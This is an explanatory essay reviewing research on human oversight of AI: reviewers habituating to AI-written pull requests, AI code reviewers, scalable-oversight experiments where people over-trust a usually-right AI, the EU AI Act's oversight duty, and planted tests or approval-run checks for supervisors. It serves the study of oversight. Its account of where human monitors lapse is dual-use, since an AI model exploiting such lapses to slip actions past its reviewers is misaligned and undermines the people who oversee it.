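Developers usually propose changes to shared code in a pull request, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over about seven months in 2025, each of whom reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. As reviewers gained experience, they also wrote about a fifth fewer comments on specific lines of code.

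Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers have less to comment on when they find fewer problems. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

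*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers, 93 percent of whom had seen an AI comment on a pull request they were reviewing. Among developers who were asked how they responded to AI comments, most said they checked whether the comments were valid.

Checking an AI reviewer's comments takes time and can draw attention away from everything else. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code either unaided or starting from an automated review. Those with the automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more trivial problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and were no more confident. Because the reviewers kept working but looked in different places, the result fits theview that people make different mistakes more closely than the view that they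 put in less effort. The AI reviewer was an early version of ChatGPT, and a current model would presumably point to more of the serious problems.

An AI reviewer also affects the people who submit code. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub after it introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. Submissions rose sharply at first, which gave the people who run the projects more to review. Human submissions later became fewer and smaller, while the number from automated accounts stayed high. Reviews of human submissions became faster, but reviews of automated ones took longer. An employer who adds an AI reviewer to save supervisors' time may therefore give them more to supervise.

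### Checking an AI that is usually right

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can check an AI that knows more than they do. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report two experiments on this problem. Participants answered hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. They knew that it was usually, but not always, right.

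In the first experiment, 192 people gave their own answer and a probability, questioned a chatbot and then answered again. Half of them also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent, below the 75 percent they would have reached by always copying the AI's answer.

They trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. On average, someone who started at 50 percent would have moved to 82 percent confidence in the AI's answer when it was right and 69 percent when it was wrong. Those who had read both arguments moved less towards the AI and did better when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate, because they had less confidence in an AI that was usually right.

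People in the second experiment had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They recorded a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it.

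After spending 20 minutes checking the AI's answer, people were more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Another possible reason is that a wrong answer can contain many correct statements, so someone who verifies several of them has some reason to trust the rest.

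Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers, and they were right 73 percent of the time. This figure is rough because the group was so small, but it suggests that deferring to the AI can waste useful independent judgment. Suppose a person and an AI are right 73 and 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 61.5 percent of questions, and 89 percent of those shared answers will be right. The other 38.5 percent of questions can go to an expert. If the person copies the AI instead, they will always agree, so comparing their answers won't help identify the wrong ones.

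An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, since people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably relied on their own knowledge where they had it and on the chatbot where they didn't. That strategy works less well as models learn more of what people know.

### What supervisors need

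Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor can be effective only if she is able to intervene, knows enough to see when she should, controls her own attention and wants to do the job properly (summarised in Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). A developer clicking through her hundredth permission prompt can stop the agent, but she probably isn't paying enough attention.

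In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors read at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. They found the workload manageable but the work repetitive. They could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and for the first two months the comments had no effect.

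The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work less dull, and a page for sharing odd conversations, which gave them a sense of community. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, but only once, and doubts remained about whether the work mattered.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for a good answer. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. A better screen could show tutors where they disagree, but as Faas and colleagues point out, someone in charge still has to decide what the assistant should do. Until someone does, no one can count a supervisor's mistakes, so no one can tell whether she is becoming more or less careful.

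*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that treats such problems as matters of organisation and divides oversight into layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns over weeks and can have the system retrained, and a third enforces laws and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in its accuracy. The radiologist then doesn't have to catch everything, but the effort model suggests that she may also check less carefully if she expects the safety officer to find what she misses.

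### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and asks providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

Critics doubt that requiring people to oversee a system makes them able to do it. Gaube and colleagues, citing Green (2022), write that oversight may be beyond human ability in some situations. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

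The experiments give this criticism a good deal of support, particularly where the law relies on awareness. Recchia's participants knew that the AI made mistakes but still became more confident in its wrong answers. The developers who knew about security incidents approved more actions carelessly. A hospital could train its staff about automation bias and put a qualified person at every screen and still not catch many more errors.

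Defenders of human oversight can reply that these are failures of design. Gaube and colleagues propose that oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing someone is not enough. The organisation also has to give that person time, training, information and the power to intervene. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that oversight is an empty formality, but a weaker one to the charge that people cannot do the job, because listing the conditions for success does not show that anyone can meet them. An organisation that wants to rely on human oversight should have to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

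### Checking the supervisor too

A supervisor might pay more attention if she knew a machine was also checking her. To test this, researchers could tell a random half of supervisors that a program will re-examine their approvals and report mistakes to a manager, without showing anyone its verdicts during the work. They would then compare how many bad actions each group approved and how many good ones each rejected.

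None of the experiments on coding agents or fact-checking described here tested whether people supervise an AI differently when they expect to be evaluated. Anthropic's testers come fairly close, since they knew that someone was evaluating them, and this evidently did not make them vigilant. But they did not know that their approvals mattered, and there was no comparison group that expected no evaluation. Tennis umpires knew exactly what Hawk-Eye would check, but they were judging balls rather than an AI's work. The radiologists were supervising an AI, and when its finding was kept in the patient's file, where others could use it against them, they moved towards the AI's answer.

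Under the effort model, checking the supervisor might achieve less than an employer hopes. If a monitor blocks most of the dangerous actions she approves and reports her each time, she mostly risks a report rather than a disaster. Unless she minds a report at least as much as a disaster, she has less reason to examine the AI's actions than she would with no monitor.

### Planted tests, written reasons and judging first

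Employers can measure attention by planting dangerous actions among the real ones, as Anthropic did. A few are enough. Someone who catches 90 percent of dangerous commands has a 92 percent chance of catching at least four out of five planted ones, compared with about 0.15 percent for someone who catches 13.6 percent.

Anthropic's testers didn't know they were being tested, so their case doesn't show whether such tests also keep people attentive. Knowing about the tests might make supervisors more attentive, since the call-centre employees cheated less when they were more likely to be caught. But supervisors who know about the tests may learn to recognise them, or may reject anything unusual to be safe. An employer would so have to vary the planted actions and also count the harmless actions that people reject.

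Yu and colleagues suggest a check that takes less effort, in which a second person inspects the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. This could work for pull requests. If a reviewer normally approves 42 percent of them, the rate among the most experienced reviewers in their data, all ten reviews in a set would be approvals by chance only about once in 6,000 sets. The check would not work for permission prompts, because at an approval rate of 97 percent, even a careful person has a 40 percent chance of approving any given 30 in a row.

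There is little evidence that requiring people to write down their reasons makes them more accurate. The last 39 freelancers in Recchia's second experiment had to explain every answer and earned $15 for each correct one, whereas explanations had been optional for the first 67. Among those without the AI's research questions, both groups were right 74 percent of the time. The comparison is weak because the researchers changed the pay and instructions together and did not assign people to the groups at random, but it gives no sign that explaining helped. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which people who had to justify their judgements were no more accurate. A log of an agent's actions can still help a manager find out afterwards what went wrong, but only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept or audited one.

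There is better support for asking supervisors to judge a case before they see the AI's answer, since people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation first. However, everyone in both of Recchia's experiments recorded an opinion first, and they still ended up more confident in the AI's wrong answers. They might have deferred even more without that step, but the experiments had no group that skipped it. The first opinion may be most useful if the employer keeps it, because the employer can then send cases where the supervisor disagreed with the AI to someone else, even if she later changes her mind.

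Nobody can form an independent opinion on hundreds of permission prompts a day, so this measure suits larger decisions, such as whether to accept an agent's plan. Many supervisors would welcome fewer and larger decisions. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. Supervisors may be less keen on forming their own opinion first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried two versions of an AI review tool and generally preferred the one that showed them the AI's review at the start.
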